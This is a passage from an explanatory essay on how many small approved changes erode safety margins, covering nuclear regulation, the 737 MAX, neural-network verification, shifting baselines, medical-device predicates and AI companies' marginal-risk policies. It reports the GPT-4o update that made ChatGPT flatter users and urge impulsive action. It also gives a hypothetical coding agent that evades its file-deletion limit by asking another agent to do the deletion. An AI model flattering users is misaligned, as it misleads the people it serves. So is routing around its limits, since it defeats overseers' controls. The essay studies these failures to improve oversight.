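| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
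|---|---|
| Less than 0.000001 ("very small") | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 0.0001 |
| More than 0.00001 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose an owner makes fifteen changes, each of which adds 0.0000008 to a plant's calculated risk of core damage. Each change is "very small", but together they add 0.000012, which is more than the NRC would normally consider in a single proposal. The total passes the "very small" limit at the second change and the 0.00001 limit at the thirteenth. If the risk started at 0.00003, it has risen by 40%.

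To guard against this, the guide states that an application should report the cumulative impact of previous changes and the trend in risk when a result approaches a threshold. Each change in the example is at 80% of the first threshold, so it ought to trigger this reporting. Sixty changes of 0.0000002 would add the same total, but each would be much further below the threshold. The guide separately covers the tracking of cumulative changes, but its basic principle used to be more explicit about them. In a draft that the NRC (1997) described, risk increases "and their cumulative effect" both had to be small, whereas the current summary of the principle mentions only the proposed increases.

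Adding up the increases also gives only an approximation, because changes can interact, as the extra heat and reduced flow did in the reactor cooling example above. Analysts therefore need to put all the changes into one model and rerun it.

Even then, the model may omit some of the changes that mattered at Texas City. The NRC acknowledges that risk calculations cannot explicitly assess how organisational performance affects risk. It also worries about changes that affect a whole class of equipment. For example, if many valves are tested less often, unexpected wear could make several fail from the same cause. The NRC expects owners to introduce such changes slowly when the analysis is uncertain and to check that the equipment performs as predicted.

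In July 2026, the NRC proposed to let owners use calculated risk to show that a change under 10 CFR 50.59 causes no more than a minimal increase. Owners with an acceptable programme for validating their calculation methods could also change some of them without NRC review, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains. The NRC planned to issue the final rule on 29 December 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

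A good risk calculation can reveal dangers that a reviewer's judgement misses, so the first proposal could improve some decisions. But it would also let owners approve more changes because the calculated risk of each is small, which makes a running total more important. The second proposal would give owners some control over the measurement as well as the change, an arrangement that worked out badly at JPMorgan.

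### A flight-control system that outgrew its analysis

A running total is useful only if the analyses behind it describe the system as it is now. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS to compensate for how its larger engines affected handling. The software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. According to Barkett and colleagues, it began as a minor system for rare, steep angles. Boeing then gave it more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable.

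The safety analysis that Boeing gave the US aviation regulator became outdated. Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that it described a system able to move the tail by 0.6 degrees, while the version that entered service could move it by 2.5 degrees. The analysis also failed to account for the system resetting after the pilot responded, which let it push the nose down again. Two pushes could therefore move the tail 5 degrees, roughly the limit of its travel in that direction, rather than the 1.2 degrees that two pushes of 0.6 degrees would produce. Faulty sensor data activated the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

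Even a sound analysis of the 0.6-degree system would not have justified approving the later one. A practical defence is to list the assumed values at the front of every hazard assessment and treat the assessment as expired once any of them changes. The engineer who increases the tail movement then has to reconsider how many sensors the system needs, even if another team has already decided.

### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

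On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

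One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Like the bypass at Flixborough, this addition had a sensible purpose but weakened an existing safeguard.

OpenAI did test the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were good. So the failure was partly in what OpenAI measured, and testing all the changes together will still miss a harm that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's explanation is also tentative, and because the changes arrived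 together rather than over years, the case is better evidence about interactions between changes than about slow drift.

Ten changes can form 1,023 combinations, counting each change alone, but developers can look for interactions without testing them all. They can compare the full combination with the previous version, then test ten more versions that each leave out one change. If sycophancy falls sharply when they remove the new reward, they have found a likely contributor with 11 tests. They could still miss a case in which either of two changes is enough to cause the harm, because removing one would leave the other. If the full combination looks bad and no single removal helps, they should start removing changes in pairs.

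### Reviewing every change since a fixed date

A periodic review should treat everything since a fixed date as one large proposal and ask whether anyone would approve it today. The choice of date is a separate problem, but it must not move forward just because a review has taken place. The review could go as follows:

1. List every change, including replacements in kind, temporary fixes, emergency changes, staffing and budget cuts, and changes to the limits themselves. Then walk through the plant, or inspect the running software, to find changes that never reached the log. Ask operators and maintenance staff what they now do differently.

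2. Sort the list by the hazard or safeguard that each change affects, not by the department that made it. At Texas City, this would have put the drum, the trailers and the control-room staffing on the same page.

3. Compare the values assumed in each safety analysis with the system's current values. If one has moved outside the range that the analysis covers, suspend the approval that depends on it or restore the old value until someone has redone the work.

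4. Calculate the risk with all the changes in place and compare it with the risk on the fixed date. Where no trustworthy number exists, as with staffing, write down which safeguards are weaker and which others now depend on them. Do not enter a zero.

5. Set an allowance for the total before starting, and review early if half of it has gone. With an allowance of 0.00001 a year and changes that each add 0.0000008, the seventh change would trigger an early review. A limit on the number of changes is useful too, since a plant that makes 50 a year would make 250 between five-year reviews.

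6. Give the decision to people who did not approve the original changes, and include both specialists and those who run the system. They need the power to reverse a change that passed its own review. If the total exceeds the allowance, the owner should remove or offset enough of the added risk before making another change that increases it.

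## Re-verifying each new version of an AI model

Most modern AI is built on neural networks, and numbers called weights determine how a network behaves. Reviewers of a chemical plant can usually list the parts that changed, but retraining a neural network may alter nearly all of its weights. A proof covers one set of weights, so it does not automatically apply to the next version, however small the update.

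To show that version *n* + 1 still meets the specification, a developer has to prove that the new weights give an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. The proof does not cover inputs outside that set, harms the specification does not mention, or errors in the world model.

### How a verifier bounds every output

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. A verifier works with whole ranges of inputs, whereas a test tries one input at a time. In an example from *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022), one input lies between 0 and 0.1 and another between 0.3 and 0.4. One neuron adds five times each input, so its total must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Another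 subtracts five times the second input from five times the first, so its total lies between −2 and −1 and its output is always zero. The verifier carries these ranges through to the final layer and checks that every value in the last range is acceptable.

The ranges ignore how neurons depend on one another, so they tend to be too wide, and a verifier may fail to prove a property that holds. Complete verifiers split the problem into two cases, one where a neuron's total is negative and one where it is not, so that they can calculate tighter ranges for each. They keep splitting until they have proved every case or found a real violation. A network of 300 neurons has about 10^90 combinations of cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by choosing their splits well, but a proof can still take a long time.

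### Reusing the old proof's cases

Incremental verification starts from the cases that worked last time. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, describe a tool called IVAN that works as follows:

1. Verify the old version and record every split as a branching tree.
2. Remove the splits that did little to tighten the ranges.
3. Start verifying the new version from the cases in the shortened tree.
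4. Check every one of those cases with the new weights, and split further wherever the check fails.

The fourth step makes the result a proof about the new version, since the old proof is only a guide to where to look. In IVAN's best case, the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28 and the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2. Larger updates usually brought smaller gains. On one network that recognizes handwritten digits, IVAN was 4.4 times as fast as a fresh proof after the developers rounded the weights to 16 bits, but only twice as fast after they rounded them to 8.

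More recent tools reuse other parts of the old proof. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) presents Olive, which first checks the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems, Olive was much faster than IVAN when the new version violated the property and about as fast when the property held. This helps developers reject bad updates quickly, but approving a good one still requires checking every case.

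In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li (2025) instead save the smallest combinations of neuron states that the old proof showed to be impossible, and check whether they are still impossible in the new version. This also works after pruning, which removes some of the network's connections or neurons. But in three of the 32 tests on pruned networks, the saved combinations could not guide the search, and the tool did much worse than a solver starting from scratch.

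*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar-sounding method that made verification up to 1.9 times as fast by reusing its record of impossible combinations across questions about the same network. The method's guarantee does not apply once the weights change, so it does not help with updates.

### Transferring a proof between similar networks

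Proof transfer saves work by letting the verifier stop partway through the network. The 2022 tool, FANC, builds a template by taking the ranges at a middle layer of the old version and widening them for as long as it can still prove the property from there onward. It then adjusts the template until the property is also provable through the later layers of the new version. After that, the verifier only has to carry each set of inputs as far as the middle layer. If the resulting ranges fit inside the template, the proof is finished.

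In the example above, suppose an update raises one of the first neuron's weights from 5 to 6. The neuron's total can now reach 2.6 instead of 2.5. If the adjusted template allows anything from 1.2 to 2.8, the new range still fits.

The saving depends on how often the ranges fit. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the running time as a share of the time without templates:

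1 + *c* − *ρ*(*L* − *k*)/*L*

Here *c* is the extra work of making and checking templates, *ρ* is the share of problems that fit a template, *L* is the number of layers, and *k* is the layer with the template. With seven layers, a template at the third layer, and 5% extra work, verification is about 1.4 times as fast as without a template if 60% of problems fit, but slightly slower if only 5% fit.

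Das and colleagues studied reuse across problems on a single network with seven layers of 200 neurons. They found that templates have little chance of helping when different inputs leave different neurons uncertain, because a template wide enough to cover them all is too loose to prove anything. Their tool drops templates in such cases, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method. Transfer between versions probably has the same weakness, since it uses the same kind of template.

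### Bounding the difference between two versions

Differential verification bounds how far apart the outputs of two versions of a model can be when both receive the same input. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by 5, and an update changes the weight to 5.1. The old output is between 0 and 5, and the new one is between 0 and 5.1. Those ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 5.1, but because both versions receive the same input, their outputs can differ by at most 0.1.

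*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced an early method of this kind, which pairs the neurons of the two networks and checks each pair together. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, developed a faster tool, VeryDiff. Because both networks receive the same input, VeryDiff starts with a difference of zero, then calculates at each layer how much the changed weights could add to it. If the final bound is too loose, it divides the set of inputs in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

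The method did not help prove that two versions always choose the same category, and it slowed the work down. It did help when Teuber and colleagues required the two versions to agree only where the old one was confident. On networks that classify particles at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such cases, compared with 18 for a leading general verifier. Teuber and colleagues warn that this advantage may shrink as the two versions' weights become more different.

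| Tool | Networks tested | Reported speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN (2023) | 300 to 9,508 neurons | Average of 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 for aircraft collision avoidance | Verifiers starting from scratch |
| MUC-G4 (2025) | 20 to 200 neurons for digits, 300 for collision avoidance | Average of 9.2 times for digits and 14.1 for collision avoidance | Its own plain solver |
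| FANC (2022) | Four types of image classifier | Median of 1.55 times after rounding and 1.48 after pruning | A verifier starting from scratch |
| VeryDiff (2024) | Several kinds, including 300 neurons for collision avoidance | Median of 15.4 times for collision avoidance | A leading general verifier |

The speed-ups are not directly comparable. Li and Li measured theirs against a deliberately simple solver, and VeryDiff proves that two versions are similar, not that either is safe.

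*SimCert* (March 2026) offers a probabilistic certificate because worst-case bounds on the difference can become very wide by the final layer. This certificate is easier to obtain but weaker, since it may allow large differences on rare inputs. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (March 2026) shows how a certificate for a pruned network can carry over to the original if the margin is more than twice the largest difference between the two networks' outputs.

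### Spending a margin across versions

A bound on the difference between the old and new versions' outputs guarantees safety only if the old version had enough safety margin to absorb that difference. Suppose a network sets the speed of a warehouse vehicle, and a full proof shows that the speed stays at least 0.30 metres per second below the limit in every covered situation. VeryDiff or a similar tool then shows that each update changes the speed by at most 0.04 metres per second.

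After seven updates, the speed could have risen by as much as 0.28, which leaves a margin of at least 0.02. All seven versions therefore pass without a full proof. After the eighth, the possible rise is 0.32, so the difference bounds can no longer rule out a violation. The eighth version may still be safe, because some updates may have lowered the speed, but the developer needs a full proof to find out. If that proof shows a margin of 0.25, six more updates can pass on difference bounds alone, but if the margin is 0.05, only one more can.

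The margin runs out sooner when a property compares two outputs. Suppose a network has to score "stop" at least 0.30 higher than "go", and each update can move either score by 0.04. One score can fall while the other rises, so each update may use up 0.08 of the margin. Three updates pass, but the fourth needs a full proof because the total could reach 0.32.

Developers can avoid this running total by certifying a region of weights in advance. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region in which every possible set of weights meets a requirement. If an update falls outside the region, they move it to the nearest point inside. The guarantee still holds after a hundred updates, because it depends only on whether the final weights are inside the region. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning. But the calculated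 bounds get looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The requirement in these experiments was a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, so the certificate did not rule out every mistake.

A full proof re-establishes the safety margin only for the hazards that the specification covers. Suppose the vehicle's specification limits its speed when someone is standing in its path, but does not mention people who step out from behind shelves. Training rewards faster deliveries, so successive versions take blind corners at 1 metre per second, then 1.5, then 2.5. Each version gets a full proof, with the same margin of 0.30. The developer's records show no loss of safety, although a person stepping out has less and less time to get clear. Tightening the specified limit could lead later versions to take corners faster still, because corners would be one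 of the few places left to save time.

### When an unchanged specification stops covering the danger

The same specification can be adequate for one version of a model and inadequate for the next, sometimes because the next version has new abilities. Suppose a company proves that a coding agent never deletes a file outside its own folder. This covers the danger while the agent can only read and write files. The company then lets the next version send messages, and that version asks another agent to delete a file outside the folder. The specification still holds because the coding agent itself deleted nothing.

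New uses can have the same effect. If a hospital buys the warehouse vehicle, the vehicle may encounter patients trailing tubes across the floor, and a rule about distance from a person's body doesn't cover the tubes. The developer may not know about the sale. The surroundings can also change while the model and its use stay the same, for instance if another company's vehicles arrive in the warehouse and brake without warning.

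One defence is to write down every harm that the specification leaves out and the reason for omitting it. For the coding agent, one entry might be deleting files through another agent, omitted because the coding agent cannot send messages. Whoever adds messaging then has to revisit that entry. Like listing the assumed values at the front of a hazard assessment, this precaution is limited because nobody can list a harm they haven't thought of. New versions therefore also need open-ended testing by people who look for harms outside the specification.

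### What developers do for large language models

No comparable proof exists for large language models. They have billions of weights, and nobody has a formal specification for something as broad as "gives no dangerous advice". Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used text representations from large commercial models, but they froze those models and certified updates only to one simple layer on top, which classified hate speech or sentiment.

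Developers instead repeat their evaluations on each version, but small changes are hard to detect this way. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts and an update raises this to 1.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 20,000 independent prompts for each version. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce that number. A test with 500 prompts would usually miss the change, and a few such updates could double the rate.

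Some developers also write safety cases, the structured arguments described earlier, which they must update along with the model. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway to explain how an approved case can go out of date. Operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centre line in good weather to clear the runway sooner. If nothing goes wrong, they may not notice that it no longer matches its safety case. Denney and Pai propose linking the case's claims and safeguards to measurements that show which parts of the case no longer hold and how the risk has changed. For a language model, a claim that a filter blocks a certain kind of request could lapse whenever the model or filter changes, until someone repeats the test.

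Developers also need a rule for when to repeat the whole assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since revised, set two triggers. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements. The company counted from the last fully assessed model, so two updates that each doubled effective compute would together have triggered a new assessment.

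### What regulators count as a large enough change

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices carry out some updates without a new application if it has already authorised a predetermined change control plan covering them. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification".

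| | FDA change control plan | EU "substantial modification" |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the planned changes | The FDA, when it authorises the device or a later application | The provider or an outside assessor, depending on the system |
| What needs a new assessment | A significant change outside the plan | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| Combined effect of changes | The FDA's guidance asks makers to assess it | The definition does not mention it |

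Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays of adults. Under either the FDA's or the EU's rules, it could plan to retrain the software on images from new scanners and set a minimum accuracy that each version must reach. Using the software on children would need a new assessment if the original one covered only adults. The FDA's approach is stronger against drift in one respect, because the FDA asks makers in its guidance to compare the modified device with the version that has none of the changes, and to consider all the changes together. The EU duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so providers need to check the date for their own systems.

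Both rules apply when the product changes. If a hospital stops having a radiologist check the software's results, the software itself hasn't changed, so neither rule necessarily requires a new assessment. Monitoring after sale has to detect that kind of change.

The EU treats general-purpose models, such as large language models, separately. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can quickly erode a model's safeguards even when the people doing it mean no harm, and fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the one-third threshold.

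The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, also from July 2025, has a better trigger. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their safety reports when something seriously weakens their argument that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, access to new tools or a change in how people use the model. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The six-month deadline matters because the other triggers work only if someone notices the change.

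## Keeping a fixed reference for judging change

A developer who compares each new version only with the last can miss a large change made in small steps. People who judge the present against their own memories have the same problem, because those memories may not go back far enough.

### How each generation resets normal

In a short 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses from there. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as normal. If stocks fall by 40% in each of three generations, each generation reports a 40% loss, but only about 22% of the original fish remain.

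McClenachan, in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured such a loss from photographs. Boats that take paying passengers fishing from Key West hang the day's largest fish on a board at the dock. The boards had not changed size since the 1950s, so McClenachan used them as a scale to measure 1,275 fish in photographs from 1956 to 2007. The average weight of a trophy fell from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. In the late 1950s, large groupers made up 66% of the weight on the boards, but by 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers, most of them less than 40 cm long. Some of the older photographs also show smaller fish piled on the dock because nobody thought they were worth hanging up.

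The price of a trip hardly changed, staying between $40 and $48 a day in 2007 dollars. McClenachan suggests that the fishing community's baseline had shifted. That is plausible, but customers may also have been paying for a day at sea, and many of those in 2007 had probably never seen a catch from 1957. By custom, the passenger who catches the largest fish wins a small pool of money, even if that fish is small. The photographs are therefore much better evidence that the fish shrank than that people forgot how big they used to be. Even the oldest photographs do not show an untouched reef, since commercial boats had been catching large groupers since at least the 1880s.

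Papworth and colleagues (2009) distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what older people saw, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves. They compared villagers' beliefs about local birds with actual records, because without records a difference between older and younger people's accounts could be nostalgia. They warned that memories can become distorted over time and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring, according to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009).

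Later studies disagree about how much this matters. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that it found generational amnesia, and personal amnesia in a few people. For two of the three most threatened species, older people were more likely to know about the decline and to support conservation. But *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found that experience had no significant effect on how abundant people thought species were. It also calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. So generational forgetting probably happens, but it may not be large. Organisations may be more exposed to it than villages, because staff turnover can replace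 a whole generation in a few years.

### When people widen a category instead

Shifting baselines make people more tolerant, as when NASA's managers came to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter. Experiments have also found people becoming stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students up to 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. When the researchers cut this to 6%, the students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same thing happened when threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rarer. Telling students to be consistent did not prevent the shift, and offering $10 to the five most consistent seemed only to weaken it.

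This probably happens because people judge each case against others they have seen recently. When clear cases become rare, a borderline one stands out more. The effect also reversed when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, with students calling fewer of the borderline dots blue.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot test with 51 people, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened the category of blue, but the same people narrowed it when they were told after each answer whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while with feedback, they notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become cautious about saying "yes".

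| What happens to the problem | Do judges learn whether they were right? | Likely change in the category |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes rarer | No | Widens |
| It becomes rarer | Yes, after each decision | Narrows |
| It becomes more common | No | Narrows |

A system drifting toward its boundary will often produce more faults, as in the last row, so its reviewers may call fewer of them serious as the danger grows. When a safety programme succeeds, faults become rarer, but its reviewers may keep reporting the same number of problems. In real workplaces, people usually notice a false alarm much sooner than a missed danger. This probably pushes reviewers to narrow what they count as serious, although neither group of researchers tested it.

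Replacing the reviewers with software might not help. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a neural network to sort items into two categories and then tested it when one category was rare. It missed 39% of the rare items and hardly any of the common ones. Their network was tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how a large language model would grade safety reports, but a company that uses one should check for the same bias.

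### Chains of equivalent medical devices

A formal procedure can lose its original reference even when no one has forgotten it. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, a company can sell many medical devices in the United States without a clinical trial if the agency agrees that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and so may its own predicate, back to devices that were on sale before the law changed in 1976.

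*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain from DePuy's ASR XL hip back through 95 devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. About 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide in 2010.

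The chain had two faults. First, DePuy had matched three features of the hip to different predicates, but no earlier device had combined all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Second, the chain ended at three hips from before 1976 that surgeons had long since stopped using because patients so often needed another operation. Even a perfect comparison with those three would not have shown that the new hip was safe, because a fixed reference also has to be a good one.

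A long chain of devices can end with an unsafe one even if the first was safe. Suppose 3% of patients need a second operation with the original device, and reviewers cannot detect an increase of a tenth or less in that rate. If each new device raises the rate by a tenth, it reaches 7.8% after ten generations and 12.5% after fifteen, although every device looked equivalent to the one before.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, through a network of 50 devices. The FDA had filed them under 15 product codes, including those for surgical gauze and operating tables. Each new code in the chain leading to a device is a quick sign that the chain has moved to a different kind of product and that someone should assess the total change since the chain began.

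Descent from a recalled device is, on its own, weak evidence that a device is dangerous. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* found that 32 of 51 hip devices approved in the year to May 2020 had links to predicates recalled for design faults, but a single device can have as many as 242 descendants, so a few faulty ones connect to much of the market.

AI devices use the same route. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) studied those cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third originated from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 50 of the 141 main predicates used for AI devices in 2024 had no AI. Among 24 devices cleared this way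 for intensive care, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* identifies three whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image. Only a few recalls so far may have involved the AI itself, so the main reason for concern is how little the comparisons with predicates can prove.

### Marginal risk

Some AI companies judge a release partly by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk from tools people can already get. In February 2025, Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed a similar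 adjustment if it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so these clauses may have changed.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, withholding another that explains it equally well protects almost nobody and may send users to the less careful company. Without such a comparison, a developer would also have to answer for information that has been in libraries for decades.

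If each release is compared with the tools already available, the baseline rises each time. Suppose a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 5% chance of completing some dangerous task, and companies accept any release that raises the chance by no more than 3 percentage points over the best existing tool. If ten releases each add 2 points, all of them pass, and the chance rises to 25%. If the increase were measured from 2021, the second release would fail, because it would bring the total to 4 points.

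OpenAI's condition about rivals slows this process but does not stop it. If the least careful developer weakens its safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own to just above that level, and may do so again if that developer weakens them further. But the same framework used a fixed reference to decide when a model's biological or chemical capability was high. The test was how much the model helped a novice compared with "tools available in 2021". That reference does not change as new models come out, though the safeguards that follow from crossing the threshold still can.

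A company that refuses to make the second release in the example may achieve little if its rivals go ahead. Each company can therefore correctly calculate what its own release adds while the total keeps rising, and no company is accountable for that total. Someone who can see all the releases, such as a regulator, needs to keep a running total from a fixed date. Companies should still publish both the addition since the last release and the addition since the fixed date, because nobody has a commercial reason to calculate the second figure.

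### A procedure for keeping the reference

1. Freeze a dated version of the system, along with the test questions, the raw answers, the grading instructions and the results. For an AI model, this means keeping the weights and the software needed to run them, because old scores alone cannot show how the old model would do on a new test. Choose a version with direct evidence of safety, not one that passed only by comparison.

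2. Compare each release with the frozen version as well as with the last one, and set a separate allowance for each comparison. Suppose the reference gives harmful answers to 1.0% of prompts, and the company allows a rise of 0.2 points since the last release and 0.5 points in total. Releases at 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.6% all pass the first comparison, but the third fails the second.

3. Have reviewers re-rate old cases blind. Mix old transcripts or incident reports with new ones, and remove the dates and the original verdicts. If reviewers once called 40 of 100 cases serious and now call only 25 of the same 100 serious, their standard has loosened. A fall from 40% to 25% in new cases over the same period would then be no evidence of improvement. Clear old examples may also steady the reviewers' judgement, since people judge each case against the others they have just seen. If software does the grading,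 keep the old grader and run it beside the new one.

4. Record why anyone retires a reference, who approved it and what replaces it. Good reasons include finding that the reference was unsafe, or that people now use the system for something else. That a new version compares badly with it is not a good reason. Keep the retired reference where reviewers can still run it.

### When old tests stop measuring

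A fixed test eventually becomes too easy for an improving AI model. Once successive versions answer every question correctly, the test cannot show how much more capable the latest one is. This is a serious weakness in a test for dangerous abilities, because full marks set only a lower limit on what the model can do. A safety test that every version passes is still worth running, since a sudden failure would show that something had broken, but it may not reveal a slow loss of margin.

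A company can keep measuring change by adding harder questions before scores reach the top of the test, and giving them to the frozen reference version too. Suppose the reference, the previous release and the latest release score 60%, 95% and 98% on the old test, and 5%, 30% and 55% on a harder one. The latest release beats the previous one by 3 points on the old test but by 25 on the harder one. If the company had deleted the reference, it would have to estimate how far the latest release had moved from it by linking each test to the next through versions that took both. This would create a chain of predicates, with each comparison depending on earlier ones. If each link had an independent error of 2 points, four links would have a combined error of 4 points.

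Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. Comparing it with a frozen version that predates the leak can help reveal this. If the frozen version scores 60% on both the old questions and a fresh set, the two sets are probably about equally hard. A new version that scores 95% on the old set and 80% on the fresh one was probably trained on some of the old questions.

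New tests let people choose a measure that makes the system look better, so someone other than the system's developers should choose the questions before seeing how the latest version scores. The questions also need to range in difficulty, because if the frozen version gets everything wrong, the new test can't measure how far the system has moved from it.

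## Measuring the distance to the boundary and setting alarms

A frozen reference shows how far a system has moved, but a supervisor also needs to know how much room is left before the boundary and how fast it is shrinking. The supervisor therefore needs leading indicators, which are measurements that change before an accident, and alarms that make somebody act on them.

### The injury rate at Texas City

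In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". BP executives had considered intervening but did not, because the injury rate had improved.

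Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. Other figures were getting worse. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and leaks and other escapes from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If these escapes happened independently, the difference between two such counts would have a standard deviation of about 32, so chance is very unlikely to explain a rise of 208. Better reporting can also raise a count, but that possibility was a reason to investigate the rise rather than dismiss it.

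The refinery's computers also held five years of data on the tower that overflowed. In 15 of its 19 start-ups, including the last, operators filled it above the range of its level gauge, which covered only five feet near the bottom of the 170-foot tower. They kept the level within that range and the pressure within its alarm limits in only one start-up. They had reason to err on the high side, because too little liquid could damage a furnace. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours across the 19 start-ups, and the low-level alarm for about five. Managers did not investigate any of the first 18 start-ups.

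BP had software for reporting when a unit went outside its operating limits, and refinery managers cited it to executives as an important control. But nobody had set an upper limit for the level in this tower or switched on the reports to managers.

BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel also warned that time without a fire or explosion "is not necessarily an indication that all is well" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

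### What to count before an accident

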